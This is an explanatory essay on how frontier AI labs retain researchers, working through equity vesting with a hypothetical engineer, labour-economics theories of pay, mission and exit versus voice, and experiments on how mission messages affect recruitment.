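# Talent Retention at AI Labs: Pay, Mission and the Movement of Researchers Between Firms

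## The labs, their researchers and the terms on which they are hired

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known. Training such a model takes very many computer chips and a fairly small number of people who know how to use them. The labs compete for those people by offering salaries, shares, access to computing power and a stated mission. Talent retention is the problem of keeping them. It affects safety as well as profits, because some of the researchers who come and go work on making the models safe.

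In a May 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times, eight sources put the number of elite AI researchers between a few dozen and about a thousand. The estimates vary because the group is loosely defined, as people whose individual work could determine whether a model succeeds or fails, and because nobody keeps a register of them.

### Researchers, engineers and what they know

*A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (Breunig, 2025) describes a research scientist at a lab as someone who forms hypotheses about how to improve models, then designs and runs experiments to test them. A research engineer builds the software that trains a model across thousands of chips at once. In practice the two jobs overlap so much that OpenAI recruits for both with a single advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. Several labs have dropped the distinction and call everyone a "member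 of technical staff". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. The title does not indicate seniority either. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and was Anthropic's chief product officer, took it in 2026. Counting researchers by job title therefore means guessing what many of them do.

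Formal credentials do not explain the scarcity. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, and about half have doctorates, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Researchers are also a minority of the people the labs now want to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, against 31% and 28% for sales and related work. Postings are weak evidence of whom a company already employs, but headcounts show the same trend. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by the end of that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had about 5,300 in September 2026, according to the commentator Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which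 took the figure from the company's prospectus. A departure rate for a whole lab therefore now mostly describes people who have never trained a model.

The people in short supply are those who have practice training models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that trains and shares open models, calls training a learning-by-doing discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. Its engineers estimate that two or three people, with enough chips, could now carry out the main training run for a model like Meta's Llama 3. The work therefore needs only a few people, but they must have done it before, and very few employers can give anyone that experience. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that the cost of chips, data centres, electricity and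 repeated experiments favours firms that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without having written it down. Published papers present the choices that worked and leave out the failed runs and the software faults that can spoil a run unnoticed. Hugging Face's team once restarted a run after the model had processed a trillion tokens (fragments of words). A June 2025 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, quotes a description of the leading researchers' expertise as "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. According to The Decoder, staff who have worked through several training cycles often receive substantial offers from competitors.

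Contracts do little to keep such knowledge at a lab. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can restrict the disclosure of particular facts, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, they do not stop a researcher from using general methods and skill in the next job. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), which maps the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations, gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. Several of its founders had led the post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text, and they took their hands-on experience of that stage with them.

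The technical secrets a departing researcher takes may be worth less than they seem. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that private information from inside a lab is worth about as much as seeing public information 2.5 months early. They add that open models are not far behind closed ones, which would be odd if the leading labs had large technical secrets. This is a guess by well-connected outsiders about information useful for safety. It does not cover skill at running experiments, which stays useful for longer. The lab also loses the researcher's contribution to a team. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists the costs of constant movement as interrupted projects, unsettled colleagues and repeated payments to recruit the same small circle.

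### The employers

Google and Meta are listed companies, so staff can sell their shares soon after receiving them. The share price depends on much besides AI, including advertising. OpenAI is private. It began as a nonprofit, and since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, with employees and other investors owning the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit side. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns nearly 10% of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so one of Anthropic's main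 rivals for staff gains when Anthropic does well.

Former lab staff have also founded companies of their own. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, once its chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. In France, researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI. Young labs often have no customers to serve and can devote most of their chips to research. Fortune (2026), covering defections from Thinking Machines, added that these labs may struggle to get enough chips, because Nvidia, the main supplier, gives priority to the established labs for their large orders. Employees who join a young lab receive shares that could multiply in value or end up worthless.

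### A pay package over four years

In a hypothetical pay package, an engineer named Maya joins a private lab on a salary of $400,000, with a yearly bonus of up to $100,000. These figures are before tax.

The lab also gives her equity, or ownership in the company. She receives 40,000 restricted stock units, each a promise of one share, worth $1.6 million at the current price of $40 a share. The lab could instead have given her stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An option to buy at $40 yields $80 if the share price is $120 and nothing if it is $30. A restricted stock unit would still be worth $30 at the lower price, so it carries less risk.

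Maya does not own the 40,000 shares yet. They vest, or become hers, over four years. The first 10,000 vest on her first anniversary, which the industry calls the cliff, and another 2,500 vest every three months after that. If she resigns the day before the cliff, she gets no shares. If she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps 15,000 and forfeits the other 25,000, which are her unvested equity.

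After two years the share price has tripled to $120. Maya owns 20,000 shares and has 20,000 units still to vest. Leaving now would cost her $2.4 million, more than the whole grant was worth when she signed. If the price had stayed at $40, she would lose $800,000 on the same units. A rival has to make up the $2.4 million before it can offer her a rise.

Her lab is private, so she cannot simply sell her shares. The lab arranges a tender offer, in which staff sell shares to investors or back to the company. The terms let her sell a fifth of her vested shares, and she receives $480,000 for 4,000 of them. Real offers are similar. In May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each. Former staff could also take part, so employees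 did not have to stay to sell their shares.

By this time half of Maya's grant has vested, and each quarter she would forfeit less by leaving. So the lab gives her a refresh grant of 8,000 units, which vests evenly over four more years. At the end of her fourth year, the lab lists on a stock exchange at $150 a share.

| Time since joining | Share price | Units vested so far | Units unvested | Value forfeited by leaving |
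|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $40 | 0 | 40,000 | $1.60 million |
| 1 year | $60 | 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.80 million |
| 2 years, with refresh grant | $120 | 20,000 | 28,000 | $3.36 million |
| 3 years | $120 | 32,000 | 16,000 | $1.92 million |
| 4 years, at listing | $150 | 44,000 | 4,000 | $0.60 million |

After the listing, Maya holds 40,000 shares worth $6 million, but a lock-up stops her from selling them for six months. If the price falls to $100 before then, she loses $2 million on paper. Lock-ups usually last three to six months, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), a Turkish report that relays CNN. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that Anthropic set a looser schedule, which let staff sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. A lock-up delays the sale of shares but doesn't require anyone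 to stay. Maya could resign the next day, keep her 40,000 shares and forfeit only $600,000, less than a fifth of what resigning would have cost her two years earlier.

Labs adjust each of these terms when a rival tries to hire their researchers. Google DeepMind shortened vesting on some packages from four years to three and made equity grants outside the usual yearly cycle, according to the Reuters story in Gulf Times. OpenAI offered a few researchers $2 million cash retention bonuses and $20 million or more in extra equity. Some researchers had to stay only one more year to keep the whole bonus.

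A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time. Google DeepMind reportedly imposes such bans on some AI researchers for six to twelve months and pays their normal salaries during that time (Fortune, 2025). In Britain, this paid period away from work is called garden leave.

### Mission and safety work

A lab's mission is its publicly stated purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Put the mission first" among the company's values. Mission motivation is the willingness to join a lab, stay there or work harder because one shares its mission.

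A lab's mission statement can change after researchers have joined because of it. Fortune counted six rewrites of OpenAI's mission across nine yearly tax filings. Willison (2026) compared the texts in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that the filing for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence, with no mention of safety. Researchers may, however, care more about what their colleagues do each day than about the wording in a tax filing.

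Safety staff work on the part of a lab's mission concerned with preventing harm. Some work on alignment, which means training models to act as their developers and users intend. Others do interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Still others test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards against misuse. Safety staff need many of the same resources as their colleagues, especially chips and early access to the newest models, and rival labs can hire them on the same terms.

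### The market since the 2010s

- 2010s: Technology companies recruit machine-learning researchers from universities. In 2013 Google buys a small company that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had formed with two students, one of them Sutskever, and Facebook, now Meta, hires Yann LeCun from New York University. Google Brain, Google's research group, becomes what Fletcher and Khan call the field's main training ground.
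- 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit. It adds a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger models.
- December 2020 to February 2021: A group of senior OpenAI staff leaves over the company's approach to safety and founds Anthropic.
- Late 2022 to 2024: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and recruiting escalates. xAI, Mistral AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab all appear.
- 2025: Meta bids for rivals' researchers with packages that reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, at first turns down an offer with bonuses worth $1.5 billion and joins Meta some months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.
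- 2026: SpaceX lists in June and Anthropic in November, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported, while OpenAI may follow in 2027. Staff at several labs sign public letters about the pace of development.

Hiring also became more concentrated before the bidding began. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia and found that the top tenth of recruiting firms made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The data cover anyone who leaves a job whose title or description matches a list of AI terms, a far larger group than the people who train frontier models.

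The main difficulty in explaining why researchers stay or leave is separating mission from money, as Anthropic's history shows. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and it recruits on that purpose, but its shares have also risen steeply. Andrew Benson, who runs a platform that tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that Anthropic's rise had certainly stopped people from leaving, because they knew what it would cost them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The company's benefits also combine the two motives, since it matches employees' donations of equity to charity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. A researcher who joined in 2023 and is still there may believe in the mission, be waiting for shares to vest, or both, and the employment record would be the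 same in each case.

Pay and mission are easier to separate as motives when someone turns down a better offer. Noam Brown, a researcher who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI was "not the best option" financially when he chose it in 2023. He joined because the company would commit people and computing power to the work that excited him. His choice is evidence that pay is not the whole explanation, though wanting to do particular research is different from being drawn to OpenAI's stated mission.

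## Theories of why researchers stay or leave

Economists would describe a choice like Noam Brown's as adding up several factors, including pay and the appeal of the work. Three theories from labour economics explain what determines how much each factor counts and when that changes. A fourth, from the economist Albert Hirschman, adds that an unhappy employee can also stay and object.

### The stay-or-leave comparison

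Suppose a researcher has an outside offer and looks one year ahead. She stays if

P + E + W + M ≥ O

P is her salary and bonus for the year, and E is the value of her equity that vests that year. W is the yearly pay she would give up to do this lab's research instead of the rival's, and M is the yearly pay she would give up for its mission. O is everything the rival would pay her that year. W and M compare two employers, so either can be negative. A researcher who thinks her lab is reckless has a negative M and needs extra money to stay.

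Maya, the hypothetical engineer, is two years into her job, and her lab's shares have reached $120. Her salary and bonus come to $500,000, and 12,000 of her units, worth $1.44 million, will vest over the next year. She would give up $200,000 a year for the work and $300,000 for the mission, so staying is worth $2.44 million to her, and she turns down a rival's offer of $2.2 million. If she cared nothing for the mission, which makes up about an eighth of that total, staying would be worth $2.14 million and she would leave.

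An outsider who knew the researcher's pay, her vesting schedule and the rival's offer could not tell how much she cares about the mission. Her refusal would show only that the work and the mission together are worth at least $260,000 a year to her. If the rival had offered $1.9 million, which is less than her pay and equity, her refusal would not show how much she values the work or the mission.

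Looking only one year ahead is a simplification, because Maya will still have 16,000 unvested units when the year ends and a rival's offer would normally include equity that vests over several years. A fuller comparison would include later years for both jobs and the risk that either company's shares fall.

### Pay for the features of a job

The theory of compensating differentials explains how the market prices W and M. A dangerous job has to pay more than a safe one that needs the same skills, and a job people enjoy can pay less. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, and the usual modern reference, for example in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, is a 1974 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen. In a later handbook chapter, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012), Rosen described the wage differences needed to "equalize the total monetary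 and nonmonetary advantages or disadvantages among work activities".

Rosen's *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* uses the theory to explain how workers with different tastes end up in different jobs. The pay gap between two employers depends on the tastes of the last person each one needs to hire. Suppose two labs offer the same work and the first pays $1 million. Three equally skilled researchers value the second lab's mission at $400,000, $100,000 and nothing. If the second lab needs only one of them, it can pay $600,000. To hire two at the same rate it must pay $900,000, and to hire all three, $1 million.

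So a lab's mission discount shrinks as the lab grows, even if nobody's feelings about the mission change. The most committed researcher now earns $400,000 more than she would need to stay, and a rival would have to offer over $1.4 million to hire her. If Anthropic's mission once allowed it to pay less than its rivals, that saving should have largely disappeared as the company grew, while its earliest staff should be unusually hard to hire away. Labs that many researchers consider careless should have to pay a premium.

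If a lab dropped its safety commitments and kept hiring the same kinds of people at the same pay, that would count against the theory. Comparing average pay across labs is a much weaker test, because researchers' skill varies too. Healthcare Economist notes that more capable workers typically have both higher wages and better working conditions, which looks like the opposite of what the theory implies. One explanation is that people who can earn more give up some of that potential pay for a better job. A lab with an attractive mission might then pay the most simply because it hires the strongest people.

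Economists have tried to reduce the bias from skill they cannot observe by following the same workers from job to job. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reviews decades of such attempts and reports persistent credibility problems. Following individuals reduced that bias but exposed others. For example, people choose when to move, often after receiving an exceptionally good offer. For AI researchers, the best evidence would be two offers made to the same person at the same time, but outsiders rarely see both.

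### Matching people to missions

In the example of the three researchers, each gets the full value of the mission just by working at the lab. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied workers who care whether their organisation achieves its purpose and so have a reason to work harder. They had public bureaucracies and nonprofits in mind. Their main result is that employers have less need for strong financial incentives when they hire people who share their mission.

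In a simplified version of the model, a researcher chooses how much effort to put into a project, and more effort makes success more likely. Let e be the probability of success, and let the effort cost her e²/2, in millions of dollars. Success is worth $1 million to the lab, which pays her a bonus b if the project succeeds. She also values success at m for the sake of the mission, so her best choice is e = b + m. The lab keeps 1 − b with probability b + m, so its best choice is b = (1 − m)/2, which means it offers a smaller bonus the more she values success for the mission's sake.

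If she does not care about the mission, m is zero, the lab offers a bonus of $500,000, and the project succeeds half the time. If she instead values success at $200,000, the lab offers $400,000 and the project succeeds 60% of the time. The lab's expected gain after paying the bonus rises from $250,000 to $360,000. She is better off too, since the satisfaction she gets from success more than makes up for the smaller bonus.

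High pay weakens this matching. A lab that pays well below the market recruits only people who care about its mission, because nobody else will accept. A lab that pays the full market rate also attracts people who don't care about its mission, and interviewers may not be able to tell the two groups apart. A steep rise in a lab's share price has the same effect, because it raises the value of every new grant even if the lab didn't intend to pay more. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about this kind of selection, in which recruits come for the money. Economists also study a separate effect, crowding out, in which large financial rewards reduce people's existing motivation.

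In *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, a review of research on the wish to benefit others, Besley and Ghatak (2018) stress that selecting the right people matters more when motivation varies from person to person. They also developed a model in which motivation changes over time, and found that limiting bonus pay goes together with giving workers a reason to become motivated. For a lab, this would mean that very large bonuses could weaken commitment to the mission among existing staff as well as recruits.

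Higher pay also attracts more applicants, and a lab can choose the best of them. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, a recruitment experiment in Zambia, found that career benefits attracted applicants who were less prosocial only at low levels of talent. A lab that rejects most applicants might therefore be able to raise pay without hiring people who are much less committed.

Matching also makes a mission harder to change. Besley and Ghatak warn that it can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. At an AI lab, people who joined because of a cautious policy on releasing models would resist loosening it, which could be a safeguard or an obstacle depending on whether the cautious policy was a good one. If the theory is right, when a lab changes its mission but not its pay, the people who leave should mainly be those who accepted less money to join. If they left at the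 same rate as everyone else, their lower pay was probably not a sign of commitment to the mission.

### Equity that rises with outside offers

Any pay that an employee would forfeit by leaving helps to keep her. A lab could promise a researcher cash on a future date and spare her the risk that its shares fall. Paul Oyer's *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004) explains why a firm might choose shares anyway. Oyer assumes that changing pay is costly and that employees get better outside offers when their own firm is doing well. Shares tend to gain value at those same times, so they help the firm keep employees without renegotiating their pay.

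Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, illustrate the argument with a firm that can promise an employee either $100,000 in deferred cash or options worth $100,000 today. If demand for her skills surges, the cash may be too little to keep her, but the options have probably gained value. If demand collapses, the firm still owes $100,000 in cash, while the options may be worth much less, which would lower the firm's total pay bill without a cut to anyone's salary.

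Maya has 12,000 units due to vest next year. When the shares stood at $40, those units were worth $480,000, so the lab could have promised her that sum in cash instead. The value of staying includes her salary, her bonus, and the work and the mission, which she values at $500,000.

| Situation | Rival's offer | Staying, if paid in shares | Staying, if paid in deferred cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market, shares at $40 | $1.00 million | $1.48 million | $1.48 million |
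| Boom across the industry, shares at $120 | $2.20 million | $2.44 million | $1.48 million |
| Rivals boom, her lab's shares stay at $40 | $2.20 million | $1.48 million | $1.48 million |

Shares keep a researcher at her lab during an industry-wide boom, when cash would not. If her own lab falls behind while rivals prosper, shares are no better than cash at keeping her, and she leaves unless the lab raises her pay. This affects all her colleagues at once, so a lab that pays in equity could lose many people within a few months of a setback.

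Oyer's argument therefore depends on a link between the firm's share price and the market for its staff. Chang (2001) describes Oyer's example of a web specialist at a financial company, whose outside offers depend on the technology industry while the employer's shares depend on finance. In Oyer's model, such a company has two alternatives to equity. It can renegotiate pay whenever an employee gets an offer, or avoid negotiations by setting total pay above the market rate. Google and Meta are in a similar position to some extent, because much of their share price depends on advertising. They should rely more on high guaranteed pay and counter-offers than a company such as Anthropic, which sells little besides AI.

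Oyer limited the argument to large firms. He told Chang that it "has nothing to say about startups", where options are a strong incentive to work hard. In Chang's example, a new employee at a large firm who creates $1 million of value for shareholders may gain less than a dollar through her own options. Frontier labs fall in between. They now employ thousands of people, but one researcher's work can still affect whether a model succeeds, so their equity may encourage effort as well as loyalty.

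Oyer and Schaefer tested the theory on grants to middle managers in American companies around 1999. They calculated how much extra effort the options would have to produce to justify the risk to employees. At one large company, each manager would have had to create an extra $63,500 of value a year through effort that cost the manager about two cents. They concluded that companies were not plausibly making such grants to motivate people to work harder. Retention was a plausible reason, because options could cost less than constantly adjusting pay if market salaries moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years.

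The data also fitted another explanation, that equity attracts optimists. A somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise by 25% a year would have preferred the actual package to an equally costly cash salary at 205 of the 216 firms. Such optimism makes money and mission even harder to separate at AI labs. Someone who believes that a lab will build very powerful AI and handle it well has reason to value its mission and to expect its shares to rise, so this one belief would increase both M and the value she puts on E.

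Equity stops giving people a reason to stay once it has vested. When her lab lists at $150 a share, Maya already owns $6 million of stock, which she keeps whether she stays or leaves. Only 2,000 more units, worth $300,000, will vest in the next year, so staying is now worth $1.3 million to her, and she would leave for the same $2.2 million offer. To keep her, the lab would have to add about $900,000 of equity due to vest within the year.

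At a private lab, vested shares can still give people a reason to stay if only current employees may sell in a tender offer. That reason disappears once anyone can sell. Public companies in Oyer and Schaefer's data reported that employees exercised about a quarter of their options as soon as they vested and about 77% within two years.

Selling shares also changes what an employee wants. With $6 million in the bank, Maya needs the next $100,000 less than before, so she may be willing to give up more pay for work and a mission she likes. This could keep her at the lab or lead her to a university, a nonprofit or her own company. So although Oyer's theory predicts departures after a listing, they do not show that money was the only thing keeping people there. It would count against the theory if departures did not rise as unvested equity ran out, or if labs whose shares lagged behind their rivals'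 kept their staff equally well.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or stay and try to put things right by speaking up (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to choose voice. Hirschman applied these ideas to customers, members of organisations and citizens as well as employees.

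An easy exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. Unvested equity can therefore weaken voice while it keeps researchers at a lab. Suppose a senior safety researcher asks her lab to delay a release for extra tests, at a cost of $5 million. Replacing her would cost $20 million. If managers think there is a 40% chance that she will resign over a refusal, refusing has an expected cost of $8 million, so they agree to the delay. If she has millions of dollars in unvested equity, they may put the chance at 10%. The expected cost of refusing is then $2 million, less than the cost of the delay, so they refuse.

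Easy exit can also weaken voice by removing the people most likely to speak. Hirschman described cases, including Nigeria's railways and public schools, in which exit did not improve matters and "fatally weakened" voice because the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members had left. If a lab's safety standards slipped, the staff who cared most about them would have the strongest reason to leave, and the lab could lose its best-informed critics. Its revenue might not suffer, so managers would have little reason to treat the departures as a warning.

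These two effects work in opposite directions, so the theory does not imply that easier exit is generally good or bad for safety. Roughly, voice should be strongest when staff could leave but have not yet done so. Hirschman later wrote that he had treated exit as generally free, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. The American protests that followed the 1970 invasion of Cambodia made him reconsider his assumption about voice. His assumption about exit does not fit AI labs with unvested equity, where a researcher may have to give up millions of dollars to leave.

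People who sacrifice a lot to join something may be slower to criticise it. Hirschman argued that emigrants to America had given up so much that they felt compelled to be happy there, but that they could speak up with unusual force if their doubts became too strong to suppress. A researcher who chose a lab for its mission over a much larger offer elsewhere might similarly defend the lab for longer than her colleagues and then object more forcefully.

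Hirschman's account would be less plausible if managers responded the same way to critics whether or not they could easily leave, and if internal objections continued with the same effect after the leading critics left.

### Staying inside or resigning

A safety researcher might object that her lab releases models without enough testing, and the lab might change little in response. She can use the inequality to compare what staying and leaving are worth to her personally, but not to work out which would do more to reduce the risk.

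One practical reason for a researcher to stay at a lab is that she can study the newest models before the public sees them, using chips that a university could not afford. She hears about decisions before they are final and can object to a release before it happens. If she leaves, the lab may replace her with someone who cares less. Resigning is also hard to reverse, and if she stays she can still resign later.

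A safety researcher who opposes her lab's decisions might resign because her presence there may support them. The lab can point to its safety team when it recruits staff or talks to legislators, and her research may make its products easier to sell. Outside the lab, she could criticise it more freely, advise a government or work for an organisation that tests models independently. Staying could also affect her judgement, because each vesting date gives her a financial reason to wait and she may come to find the lab's arguments more convincing than she would as an outsider.

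The argument about replacement is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on how a researcher's work differs from that of the person who would take her job. Little would be lost by her leaving if the lab could hire someone equally careful and equally willing to object, but much more would be lost if it left the post empty. The argument from access covers both information and resources. If Buck and Anders are right that a lab's private information gives only a short head start, information alone is a modest reason to stay. Access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power is a better one.

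Hirschman described the people who left Europe for America as having no thought of improving the countries they left or of fighting them from outside. A researcher who leaves a lab for better pay can likewise stop caring about her old employer, but one who thinks the lab's models endanger everybody cannot escape that danger by changing jobs. Her resignation helps only if it influences the lab, its rivals or the authorities, or if her next job is more useful than her last.

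Some people would resign whatever the consequences, because they could not in good conscience take part. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, regards the choice between leaving and speaking up from within as fundamentally ethical. He accepts that resigning for reasons of conscience can be right, but argues that in some important situations it is right to stay and speak up, and that doing so can be more honourable than leaving.

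The disagreement is mostly about whether a researcher's lab ever changes a decision because its staff object. She can look at how managers handled earlier objections and whether her team received the chips and time it asked for. If objections sometimes work, she has good reason to stay and make it clear that she might leave, since her resignation can put pressure on the lab only once. If they never work, staying gives her access to models but no influence over their release, so she would need to judge whether her research is useful enough to justify staying. If she decides in advance what would make her resign, she may be less likely to put it off at every vesting date.

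### Predictions

The four theories could all be partly right. Their predictions differ most clearly when an event changes only one part of a researcher's situation.

| Event | Compensating differentials (Rosen) | Motivated agents (Besley and Ghatak) | Equity as a retention device (Oyer) | Exit and voice (Hirschman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and outside offers rise across the industry | Labs with attractive missions can still pay somewhat less | New recruits care less about the mission, unless the lab selects for it | Staff with unvested equity stay; staff on cash leave or renegotiate | Threats to resign carry less weight, because leaving costs more |
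| Staff can sell their shares and have little left to vest | Wealthier staff give more weight to work and mission | Staff who joined for the mission stay longer than others | Departures rise unless the lab makes new grants | Objections carry more weight, because leaving costs less |
| A lab weakens its mission but not its pay | The lab must pay more to keep the same people | Departures rise most among those who accepted less to join | No change, unless the share price moves | Staff object, then the most committed leave |
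| Leading safety researchers resign | No general prediction | Their successors are less committed if the lab recruits on pay | No change for staff whose equity is still unvested | Objections from the remaining staff achieve less, unless managers fear more resignations |

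## Experiments on pay and mission in recruitment

Economists have collected the competing job offers that young biologists received. In other occupations, they have randomly varied how the same job was advertised and recorded who applied. These studies can separate the effects of pay and mission, which a lab's employment records cannot do. None took place at an AI lab, and most of the jobs were low-paid or lasted only a few days.

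### Competing offers to the same scientist

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were looking for long-term work after a first postdoc. For every final-round offer they held, he recorded the base salary, whether the employer let researchers publish their discoveries, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects. His main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people.

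Stern expected openness to affect pay in two opposite ways. If scientists enjoy doing and publishing their own research, employers who allow it can pay less. But some firms allow it because it gives them earlier access to useful discoveries, and they may share the resulting profits with their scientists through higher pay. Differences in scientists' ability also make it harder to compare pay between firms, as they do between AI labs.

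A made-up example shows why it helps to compare several offers made to the same person. Ana can earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $80,000 at one that allows it. Ben, a stronger scientist, can earn $150,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $120,000 at one that allows it. Ana takes the job that forbids publishing and Ben takes the one that allows it. Comparing only the jobs they accepted would suggest that firms that allow publishing pay $20,000 more, although such firms offered both Ana and Ben 20% less.

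Stern's data followed the same pattern. Across all the scientists, open employers paid slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. Among the offers each scientist held, open employers paid less. In *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Williams (2015) puts this discount at about 20%, though the estimate of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale converts to 17%. The discount remained when Stern left out university jobs.

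The method assumes that all the offers were equally serious. Williams notes that an offer legally commits the firm, and Stern found that the offers people accepted looked much like those they rejected. The method also assumes that open employers did not differ in other ways that Stern did not record. His survey asked detailed questions to reduce this risk but could not rule it out.

A scientist may also accept less pay because publications help her to get a better job later. An employer could not count on that discount for long. *The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, points out that scientists who accept lower wages today in order to publish may ask for higher wages tomorrow or leave. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industry jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. Many cared little about publishing, and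 some thought of it as a burden, but the more able scientists wanted more money than the others to give it up. A secretive firm can therefore avoid paying a premium by hiring people who don't mind, but its staff will be weaker. These were answers to hypothetical questions, which are less reliable than responses to real offers. If they are right, firms that limit publication, such as Google DeepMind, should find it hardest to make up for those limits with the strongest researchers.

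Stern's result also led the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein to a formula for the price of control, which Williams sets out. A scientist who chooses her own projects accepts a wage R. A firm that chooses for her must pay R + (1 − α)z, where α is the probability that she would have chosen the same approach and z is the extra pay she would need to work on one she likes less. If z is $500,000 a year, a lab whose plans match her own 90% of the time pays an extra $50,000, and a lab whose plans match only half the time pays an extra $250,000. In the stay-or-leave comparison, the value of control is part of W, the value of the work. Stern's data on biologists provide no evidence about M, the value of an employer's mission.

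### Messages about an employer's purpose

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) kept the work the same and varied what people knew about the employer. Posing as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, Burbano recruited 500 Americans and analysed the answers of 434. Most, chosen at random, read about the company's gifts to charity, and a control group did not. Each person then marked which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. The company picked a payment at random and gave the task only to people who had said they would accept it. Nobody could gain by overstating their minimum, because that could only lose them a task they wanted.

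People who had read about the gifts asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents in the control group. The gap of about 12% was only marginally significant. The best-rated workers reacted much more strongly. In the control group, people with a perfect approval record asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

Burbano's other experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for freelancers. The 79 applicants named their own price. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which fell to between $28 and $33 once Burbano left out the extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants. The message also mentioned excellent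 service to customers, so she could not be sure which part had mattered.

People may have asked for less because they expected a generous employer to treat them well. In a survey after the Mechanical Turk task, those who saw the charity programme as a sign of a trustworthy employer would also accept lower minimum payments. Burbano concluded that even purely selfish people could prefer a socially responsible employer. If so, some of the pay that workers give up for a mission reflects reasons other than sharing it. Her survey evidence is only correlational, however, and she treats it cautiously.

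Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, wanted to know who applies as well as what they ask for. They set up a real data-entry company, advertised in 12 American cities and emailed details to 1,103 people who showed interest. Each email offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and about half included four extra sentences saying that the company served charities at cost. The table shows the share of recipients who applied.

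| Email | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the charity message | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the charity message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The higher wage raised applications by about 32% and the four-sentence message by about 24%, so the message attracted roughly as many people as an extra $3 an hour would have. The message worked as well at $15 as at $11, so higher pay did not make the company's purpose less attractive, at least within this range.

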